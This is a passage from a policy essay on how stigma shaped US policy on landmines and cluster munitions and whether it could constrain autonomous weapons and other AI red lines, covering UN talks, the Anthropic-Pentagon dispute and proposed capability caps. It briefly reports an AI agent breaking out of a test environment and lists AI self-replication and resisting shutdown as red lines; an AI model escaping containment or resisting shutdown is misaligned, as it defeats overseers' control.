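Officials' reasons vary more by party than by year. Obama and Biden presented their limits on mines as steps towards the Mine Ban Treaty. Hegseth makes a purely military case for mines in his December 2025 Department of War memo. He writes that they protect units from being outflanked, push the enemy into places where American fire is heaviest, and save soldiers and ammunition. The memo and its attachment refer to the law of war and the Amended Mines Protocol, but not to the Mine Ban Treaty or what allies have promised.

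Hegseth still used a lot of humanitarian language. He pointed out that some American standards protect civilians better than the protocol requires, and he told the services to explore mines and alternatives that would reduce the danger further. A promise to take precautions shows little, because the law already requires them. But promises that go beyond the law suggest that even a secretary who wanted more mines thought he had to show they were not the kind that people object to.

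Petrova (2018) argues that campaigners opened such decisions, once confined to commanders and arms control diplomats, to public debate. The memo only partly supports this. Hegseth wrote a defence of mines, but he sent it to his own department, and the public learned of it from a newspaper.

Officials' stated reasons are weak evidence of their motives. Citing allies helps the case for limiting mines, so officials have an incentive to mention allies if they want limits and to leave them out if they want to use mines.

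### What Americans think of the weapons

If stigma works through public opinion, Americans should dislike these weapons for more than the damage they do in a particular attack. Allison, Herzog and Sukin tested this for cluster munitions in *Too brutal for war* (2026). In January 2023 they surveyed 1,046 American adults through the online platform Prolific, with quotas to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity.

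Respondents read that Japan was in conflict with China and Russia, and that the United States might bomb a factory making weapons for one of them. Each person rated 20 possible strikes in pairs. The researchers randomly varied the target country, the weapon, the chance of success (65% or 95%) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). This design, called a conjoint experiment, separates the effect of the weapon from the effect of the deaths it causes.

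Casualties mattered most, but with casualties and the chance of success held equal, people still approved of cluster munitions less than conventional weapons, by about 0.2 standard deviations. They preferred cluster munitions to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by about 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers call these effects moderate, though by the usual rule of thumb 0.2 is small. A randomly chosen rating of a conventional strike would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a cluster strike about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference.

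The experiment found a mild dislike of cluster munitions but did not identify its cause. It did not compare respondents who were told about the Convention on Cluster Munitions with respondents who were not, so it does not measure the treaty's effect. Respondents may also have been thinking of later deaths from duds, which the stated toll did not clearly include. The scenario did not cover landmines.

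Scholars disagree about how far such attitudes depend on principle. In studies of nuclear weapons, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that many Americans would accept a strike that killed millions of foreign civilians if it saved enough American soldiers. Allison and colleagues found more resistance, partly because they offered people other weapons to choose from. They also cite experiments suggesting that reminders of the law can change support for a strike. A direct test for mines would ask people about the same mission with and without telling them that most countries have banned mines.

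Real events suggest that public dislike of these weapons gives way easily. Polling cited by Allison and colleagues found that more Democrats supported than opposed Biden's decision to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, while most Republicans opposed it. Republicans are not usually the party more worried about these weapons, so many people were probably judging Biden or the war. Public support for a ban does not bind the government either. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, which reports another survey experiment with 1,219 respondents, notes that the American public largely favours nuclear disarmament but the government has campaigned against the treaty since 2017.

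### The case for each side

Defenders of the stigma explanation can point to restraint beyond what military need required. An army that has no use for a weapon normally leaves it in storage and says nothing. American presidents instead made public promises about mines, funded alternatives and refused to sell mines abroad. Officials also behaved as if cluster bombs had become embarrassing. They would not acknowledge the strike in Yemen, although their predecessors had openly discussed cluster bombs during the Kosovo war.

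Sceptics argue that most of this required the military to give up very little. The United States stopped making antipersonnel mines when it already had millions. Two administrations restored commanders' freedom to use them once a new president allowed it. Secrecy is normal for a covert strike on al-Qaeda, whatever warhead is used.

The sceptics' case rests on timing. The United States had almost stopped using both weapons before the treaties banned them. Anti-vehicle mines, which the treaties allow, fell out of use along with the banned mines, and the weapons came back when they were useful in a war. The same account also fits Russia, India and Israel without relying on concern for reputation.

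But the needs of the American military cannot explain why the United States stopped arming other people. It had exported millions of antipersonnel mines before the moratorium of October 1992 and exported none for the next 30 years, although some foreign armies still wanted them. The weapons' low value to American forces may also have allowed stigma to work, since a government will give up a marginal weapon to avoid criticism when it would not give up a vital one. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, Allison and colleagues likewise say that norms raise the political stakes of using a weapon without always preventing its use.

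### Which behaviour does stigma explain?

Stigma probably explains little of what the military did on the battlefield. American forces refrained from using mines mainly because they did not need them and because mines endangered their own troops. Aircraft dropped fewer cluster bombs mainly because they had guided bombs, and after 2003 ground forces had no large army to shell. Stigma may have discouraged some marginal uses after 2008, but no document or witness has identified one.

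The evidence on production is mixed. Long before Obama renounced landmine production, the Army had stopped buying mines because it had enough. With cluster munitions, stigma affected Textron, which depended on foreign sales, more than the Pentagon, which had already stopped buying them.

Stigma explains the limits on exports best. Congress cut off exports while foreign buyers still wanted the weapons, because of what mines and submunitions do to civilians. The limits withstood ordinary commercial demand for decades, but not the much stronger pressure of Ukraine's need for ammunition.

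Stigma also explains much of how officials talk about these weapons. Under both Biden and Trump, they have stressed timers and low dud rates, which distinguish the weapons they defend from the ones that gave mines and cluster munitions their bad reputation.

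## Is the same pattern appearing with autonomous weapons?

Officials defend mines and cluster shells by pointing to timers and low dud rates, and the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons rest on similar reasoning. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. A drone sent over a road to find and destroy trucks is autonomous in this sense, but one that flies into a truck its operator has picked is not.

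Autonomous weapons are the closest AI parallel to mines and cluster munitions because many of the same organisations want a treaty on them and the United States again resists one. Human Rights Watch, Mines Action Canada and PAX helped found Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for the treaty. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) describes a single community of campaigners that followed talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva and cluster munitions in Laos within two months.

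### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. Stop Killer Robots launched the following April, so the directive was not a response to its campaign. Carter's stated aim, quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, was "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead a weapon to attack the wrong target. These failures included software errors, enemy hacking and operator mistakes.

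The Biden administration reissued the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services must test the weapons in realistic conditions. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins, and a similar panel must approve them again before troops receive them. Commanders must also follow the law of war, applicable treaties and the rules of engagement. Garamone (2023) notes in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the older text already included this duty.

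The directive does not ban any autonomous weapons, including those that attack people. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it lets officials decide what level of judgment is appropriate for a given weapon. Weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attack while an operator supervises, for example, need no senior review. The deputy secretary can waive the review for others when military need is urgent. The directive also excludes mines, although a mine explodes without an operator's decision.

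This approach resembles the one percent limit on duds from cluster munitions. In both cases the Pentagon treated the problem as malfunction and set a standard for reliability. Campaigners object to autonomous weapons even when they work as intended, as they did to cluster shells. They believe a machine should not decide to kill a person, however well it recognises its targets.

### An executive policy that lasted

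Like the landmine policies, Directive 3000.09 is an executive branch policy that an administration can rewrite without asking Congress. But it has been far more stable. The Obama administration issued it, Trump kept it through his first term, and the Biden administration revised it without changing its basic approach. Over the same years, presidents reversed American landmine policy twice.

The likeliest reason is that the directive, like the lasting ban on persistent mines, costs the military little.

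This explanation is hard to test because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Auditors could count the mines that American forces scattered in 1991 and compare that number with later use. Outsiders have no such figures for autonomous weapons and do not know whether the senior officials have ever rejected a weapon.

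The directive's stability may now be ending. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, the memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. It also orders a yearly review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. No landmine policy had such a cycle. It is unclear whether Hegseth met the 3 September deadline.

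Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if a new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He put the risk to American troops and their allies first. Retired commanders had made a similar military argument against mines in 1996, and it was one of the few arguments that humanitarian campaigners and officers could share.

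Analysts outside the government disagree about how much of the directive needs to change. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain of software that finds, chooses and strikes a target as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tighter definitions within the existing text, because people often use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. The definition matters more here than it did for mines because an inspector can recognize a mine by sight, while two drones that look identical may differ in their software.

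Congress could make some limits harder to reverse, as it did with cluster munition exports. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A panel's approval is only an early step, and the 1997 Senate bill on mines failed even though a majority of senators sponsored it.

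### American votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, Computer Weekly reported. The second passed the next year by 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The United States voted for both resolutions, neither of which committed it to a treaty.

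On 1 December 2025, the United States voted against the third General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The full Assembly adopted it by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and the other opponents were Russia, Belarus, Burundi, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution only encouraged states to keep talking and called on members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish drafting elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots complained that it did not even arrange further consultations.

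On the same day, the United States voted against a resolution to hold informal exchanges on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. It did not vote against the yearly resolution supporting the Mine Ban Treaty, which only Russia opposed. The Trump administration was therefore more openly hostile to discussing rules for autonomous weapons than to an existing ban on mines. That month it also cast the first American vote against the cluster munitions resolution, so its votes on autonomous weapons probably reflect a wider change in attitude to arms control.

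Support among other states has not declined. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records the committee's vote in autumn 2026. Many of those states belong to NATO or buy American weapons, and voting against the United States on such a resolution has few consequences for them.

### The Geneva talks of 2026

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014. Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting the forum's consensus rule to prevent progress. On 31 August 2026, an expert group began its last session before the treaty's review conference. On the final scheduled day, three diplomats told Reuters that American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

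The group agreed on a text the next day. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a definition of the weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called it heavily watered down. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, which advocates for a treaty, but his account of the drafting is the most detailed available.

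The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed completing negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates worked informally all week. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all 98 were among the CCW's 128 members, they would have exceeded the two-thirds majority that the Oslo mine conference required in 1997, but the CCW's rules allowed a single objection to stop them.

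Løvold describes how the majority made concessions through the last night. It first replaced its "protocol" with an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, which states would presume to be a protocol, and then dropped that presumption. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both points. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

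On 21 November, states made the final decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The consensus requirement lets any member block the text, both while states write it and when they adopt it. States did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding or what it will contain.

The available accounts blame both the United States and Russia but give them different roles. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters story carried in The Jerusalem Post, attributes the weak outcome to Russian opposition and lists the United States and Israel among the states against binding rules. Løvold says American and Russian diplomats both weakened the text earlier in the week, but the objections he reports from the last hours are Russian. American resistance to binding rules is well documented, but it is less clear whether the United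 States would have blocked the two o'clock draft alone, because Russia's refusal meant it did not have to decide.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A diplomat told Reuters that a protocol at least remained possible, with a short deadline. Campaigners pointed out that states had been talking for more than a decade. Precedent favors their pessimism, since the CCW's talks on cluster munitions failed.

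### Is a treaty outside the forum likely?

Canada and Norway each responded to weak results in the CCW by inviting willing governments to negotiate elsewhere. Løvold argues that states serious about autonomous weapons must now do the same. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official quoted in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), is more cautious. He says the most committed states are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it stays blocked, but that their choice depends on what happens over the next two years.

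None of the seven sponsors appears to have issued an invitation like Norway's. Only two weeks have passed, and Canada took about five months in 1996. But the new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until the end of 2028. Norway had a clearer case for leaving the forum in 2006, when CCW members had failed to agree on negotiations.

Before these talks, the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the Stop Killer Robots campaign with the successful campaigns against blinding lasers, antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. Their 2021 article, *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots*, examined how each campaign framed the issue, which actors it relied on and which institution it chose. They concluded that Stop Killer Robots had modelled its strategy too closely on the earlier campaigns and was unlikely to get a binding agreement from the CCW.

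Rosert and Sauer argue in part that mines and cluster munitions are physical things that an army can count and destroy, while autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons. Mine campaigners could also show governments thousands of people who had lost legs. Activists told the Associated Press in November that armed forces have used independently attacking drones in only a few instances. Most of the drones that now kill people in Ukraine and Sudan have human pilots, so those deaths are weak evidence about autonomy. Rosert and Sauer recommended a different venue, more emphasis on ethical objections and human dignity, and a rule requiring human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon.

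Campaigners have in effect accepted some of this advice. Stop Killer Robots now calls for a mix of prohibitions and regulations to secure "meaningful human control", and wants negotiations "with all those who are willing". But campaigners dispute that the earlier campaigns are a poor guide. In *An Agenda for Action* (2022), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic drew on the mine and cluster munition treaties to argue that a process outside the CCW could work. They saw the consensus rule as the main obstacle.

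The two sides largely agree about the venue, and the November conference supports them both on that point. It doesn't test their deeper disagreement. A treaty written by willing states would still have to define autonomy and stigmatize it, which nobody has yet tried to do.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Textron had withdrawn a product, whereas Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried in 2026 to limit how the Pentagon could use its product. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

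Those limits clashed with the department's new programme. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memoranda of 9 January that called for adopting AI at wartime speed. Hegseth also wanted AI contracts to permit any lawful use. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use Anthropic excluded, but that a company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

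Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the day before. He said in a statement that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. His argument is closer to the Pentagon's own reasoning about dud rates than to the campaigners' case for a ban.

Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. A federal judge in California provisionally blocked the measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling decided whether the designation was legal.

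OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI says the contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control, and that it cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. That protection is narrow because the directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a supplier can object, but that one refusal achieves little when a competitor can replace the supplier. Textron had no American competitor that could replace it. No treaty, foreign investor or export law supported Anthropic's refusal, and the Pentagon punished the company for it.

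### Which parts of the pattern have appeared?

| Part of the pattern | Mines and cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty outside the consensus forum | Concluded in 1997 and 2008 | None; CCW talks continue to 2028 |
| American executive policy | Gave up some weapons, with reversals | Sets review and testing rules but bans no weapon |
| Action in Congress | Export restrictions became law | A Senate panel approved rules |
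| Allies' treaty obligations | Complicated storage and joint operations | None, because there is no treaty |
| Supplier | Textron stopped production | Anthropic refused two uses; OpenAI signed a contract |
| American use | Very low for about two decades | Too little public information to judge |

The United States has resisted a ban on autonomous weapons in almost all the ways it resisted the landmine and cluster munition bans, including by preferring a consensus forum and technical standards, but it has not shown the same restraint. American forces had little use for mines when they gave them up, but they expect autonomous weapons to become more useful. Hegseth has called drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation", as Deen reports. In October 2026 he proposed a separate Autonomous Warfare Command, and by 2 December officials had set near-term deadlines for establishing it,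 according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

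## Which other AI red lines could stigma enforce without American signature?

Autonomous weapons are one of ten examples in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that states would prohibit outright. More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and senior researchers at American AI companies. They want governments to reach an international agreement on these red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

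### The proposals so far

Six of the ten examples concern uses. They would bar states and companies from handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, killing people with weapons outside meaningful human control, or using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. They would also forbid undisclosed impersonation of humans, sexual or manipulative uses that harm children, and mass manipulation by systems more persuasive than any human expert. The other four concern what a system can do, whoever runs it: carry out major cyberattacks, help someone build weapons of mass destruction, copy or improve itself without permission, or keep running when people try to shut it down. According to an explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, a ban on a use forbids anyone to deploy a system for surveillance, for example, even if the system is capable of it, while a ban on a behaviour also restricts what a developer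 may build.

The organisers endorse no particular line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. In the call, they demand a working agreement in 2026, but in their answers to common questions they say they would accept a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them. Neither appears to have happened by early December. In the first six months the organisers held six workshops in five countries, where participants kept naming the same six dangers. Mass surveillance and AI control of nuclear launch were not among them.

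In early September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked for international red lines on AI (Stanciuc 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

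On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI, and includes "verification" among the matters on which the signatories want quick results, which the Canadian version does not.

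Developers that sign the Paris Call promise to disclose known risks, to support outside testing "where appropriate", and to keep a means of shutting their models down, even during training, but the Call prohibits nothing. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported CeSIA's complaint that it lacks teeth. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. Three of the largest American AI companies have therefore accepted a text that their government has not. Arms manufacturers could not do this with the mine or cluster munition treaties, because only states can join them.

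Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a global framework within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). He is stepping down after a decade in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026), so most of that year will fall to his successor. Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

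### What made mines and cluster munitions easy to stigmatise

Campaigners against mines and cluster munitions had several advantages. Fragments and duds stayed on the ground, so investigators could often work out who had made a weapon and sometimes who had fired it. Thousands of victims could describe what had happened to them. The United States had substitutes and lost little by not using these weapons. The norm could also survive many violations, since each mine an army does not lay spares someone even if other armies don't comply.

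The table applies these conditions, and two others, to three of the proposed AI red lines. The entries are judgements, and a reader could reasonably dispute several of them.

| | Mines and cluster munitions | AI control of nuclear launch | AI mass surveillance | Training beyond a capability limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see and attribute a breach? | Often, from remnants | Hardly ever before a launch | Sometimes, through leaks and contracts | Only if the developer cooperates |
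| Are there identifiable victims? | Thousands every year | None until a war | Yes, though many never find out | None from crossing the limit itself |
| Are there substitutes? | Guided bombs and ordinary shells | Human decision | Surveillance of named suspects | Less capable models |
| How much advantage does a state give up? | Little in most recent American wars | Little, unless it fears losing its leaders | A lot | Possibly more than with any weapon |
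| Does the line forbid use or development? | Both | Use | Use | Development |
| Who holds the technology? | Many armies and manufacturers | Nine governments | Many governments and companies | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| How many breaches are tolerable? | Many | None | Many | Few, and perhaps none |

### AI control of nuclear launch

In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries accepted this principle without a treaty driven by campaigners, probably because it required little sacrifice, since few leaders want to give up the most important decision they could ever make.

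Their agreement is a statement by two leaders, with no inspections. A later American president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped Obama's landmine policy. It is also narrower than the red line in the Global Call, which covers "critical command-and-control decisions" as well as the launch. If an AI system interpreted radar data and recommended a response, a president with a few minutes to decide might do little more than approve it, and both governments could still say that a human was in control.

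Outsiders would struggle to detect a breach, because launch procedures and the software behind them are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. The Soviet Union put a partly automated launch system called Perimeter into service in the 1980s, in case an American strike killed its leaders, and the public learned of it only after the Cold War. A government with the same fear today would have the same reason to automate, and it would face no foreign criticism while the system stayed secret.

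Stigma takes evidence and time to work. Mine campaigners could publicise one violation to discourage the next, but a single mistaken launch by an AI system could kill millions of people. Disapproval might still stop a government from openly adopting or defending such a system. That would have some value, because military planners would then have to hide it even from their own legislature and allies. But stigma could not reassure an adversary that no hidden system exists.

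A treaty among states without nuclear weapons would add little, because such states already have one in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. For this red line, an American signature looks easier to get than proof that the United States is complying.

### AI mass surveillance

Mass surveillance resembles mines more closely. It harms people one at a time, a ban would do some good even if some governments broke it, and police and intelligence agencies can watch named suspects instead. AI matters because an agency that could once read only a small share of what it collected can now use software to search all of it.

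Breaches are usually secret, but they do come out. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, disclosed that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, and two years later Congress ended that programme. The response also shows a weakness, because Congress gave most of the protection to Americans and left the agency with wide powers to collect foreigners' communications. Anthropic drew a similar distinction in its contract with the Pentagon, which excluded mass surveillance only of Americans.

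A red line against mass surveillance is hard to define because it has no specific object to ban, as the landmine treaty does, and governments will disagree about how many people an agency must watch, and how closely, before surveillance counts as "mass". The organisers of the Global Call cite a 2021 recommendation by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. They say all 193 member states adopted it, but it is not binding, and the United States was outside UNESCO at the time.

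American officials use the stigma against others. In 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to several Chinese AI companies, including the face recognition firm SenseTime, over the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Critics can hold American agencies to the same standard, as they can with Admiral Cooper's remarks about Iranian cluster munitions. But intelligence agencies value broad surveillance much more than the Army valued its old mines, so they probably would not give it up out of embarrassment alone.

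### Training beyond an agreed capability limit

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems become. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for restricting how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not propose where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

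Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next piece of a text it has not seen. A perplexity of four means that, on average, this uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely continuations. Researchers often report the logarithm of this number, called pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory of the Global Call, had published the company's figures a week earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him arguing that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stands.

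Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shares the goal of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees problems with using it as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. A cap would also push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and they could use the delay to find better ways of training models.

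A cap on pretraining loss would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 as equals. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that the two models had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of that group (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, gains that now take a year would take about 23 months under a cap (16 to 34 months). Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over exactly to these companies, because if they could no longer improve pretraining, they would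 work harder on everything else.

Limits on computing power can also miss advanced models. Kaplan writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A cap at 10^26, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would not have covered them. For this reason, a member of the evaluation group METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought perplexity was probably a better basis for limits than computing power.

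The dispute resembles the one over dud rates, except that outsiders could count duds in a field but cannot measure the perplexity of a model on a company's private servers. OpenAI's published measurements used its own code as the test text, so nobody else can repeat them. A shared test text would solve that problem, but a company could train its model on it. Inspectors would need access to the models, the test data and the training records.

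Crossing the limit also creates no immediate victims to photograph. Any harm would come later, from what the system did, and people might disagree about whether the extra capability caused it. Keeping to the limit could mean giving up an enormous advantage, because better models help with commerce, science, cyber defence and the design of the next model.

Developers have accepted some delay voluntarily. Constantin reports that in September OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models after an agent broke out of a test environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. These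 pauses show that companies either believe in caution or care about appearing cautious. But the pauses are short, and each company decided when its own would end. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind.

### What could replace allies, Congress and investors?

Norway and Britain got American cluster munitions removed from their territory because their own law applied there. The closest equivalent for AI is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU, even if the companies are based elsewhere. It bans certain uses, including social scoring and scraping images indiscriminately to build face recognition databases. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, so an American company has more to lose in Europe than the Marine Corps did in Norway.

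The Act does not cover the cases where the analogy matters most. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it does not regulate what American agencies do at home. A company could remove a forbidden function from its European product and still sell that function to the Pentagon. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not limit how capable those models can be, and it probably does little to constrain a model that a company uses only for its own research in California.

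European privacy law offers a more encouraging precedent. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement that thousands of American companies relied on to send personal data to the United States, because American surveillance law protected Europeans too weakly. In October 2022 Biden ordered intelligence agencies to limit their collection to what was necessary and proportionate, and set up a body to review Europeans' complaints. The United States had signed no treaty on surveillance, but it changed its rules because a foreign court could interrupt valuable business. This is the material form of the boomerang pattern, and the pressure was stronger than any that allies applied over cluster munitions. However, Biden made the change by executive order, so a later president can cancel it.

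Allies' most powerful means of enforcing a capability limit would be control over chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. Both governments could in theory make supplies of machines and chips conditional on a developer's conduct. So far, however, Washington has pressed its allies, persuading the Netherlands to restrict sales to China. Taiwan also depends on the United States for its defence, so it is hard to imagine it cutting off American companies over a red line that Washington rejects.

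Employees may matter more than they did in the arms industry. The organisers of the Global Call report that over a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their employers to keep the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic had defended. Leading researchers are scarce and can easily find other work, so a company that disgusts them could lose people it would struggle to replace. Outside campaigners want much more than red lines. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records a demand to halt frontier AI altogether.

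Congress could also regulate purchases, exports and domestic surveillance by statute. It has more reason to do so for AI than for mines, because AI can harm members' own voters.

### Can the work start without the great powers?

The Global Call's organisers cite the Mine Ban Treaty and the 2017 nuclear ban as proof that middle powers and civil society can produce binding agreements even when the largest military powers refuse to join. Bower goes further and argues that the new standard on mines then changed how those powers behaved. On this view, a coalition should write the AI rules now, while practice is still unsettled, and let reputation, trade and changes of government bring the holdouts closer to compliance.

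The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, gives some support to the idea that stigma can restrain a country that has not ratified a treaty. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975, yet it did not use lethal gas in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation was probably at least as important as the norm, since Germany had gas too. The United States later used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and denied that the protocol covered them.

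The nuclear ban is a poorer example than the organisers suggest. It shows that willing states can conclude a treaty, but no nuclear-armed state has disarmed because of it. The great powers took part in most of the other precedents on the organisers' list, including the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997. The convention's inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, much of it American and Russian.

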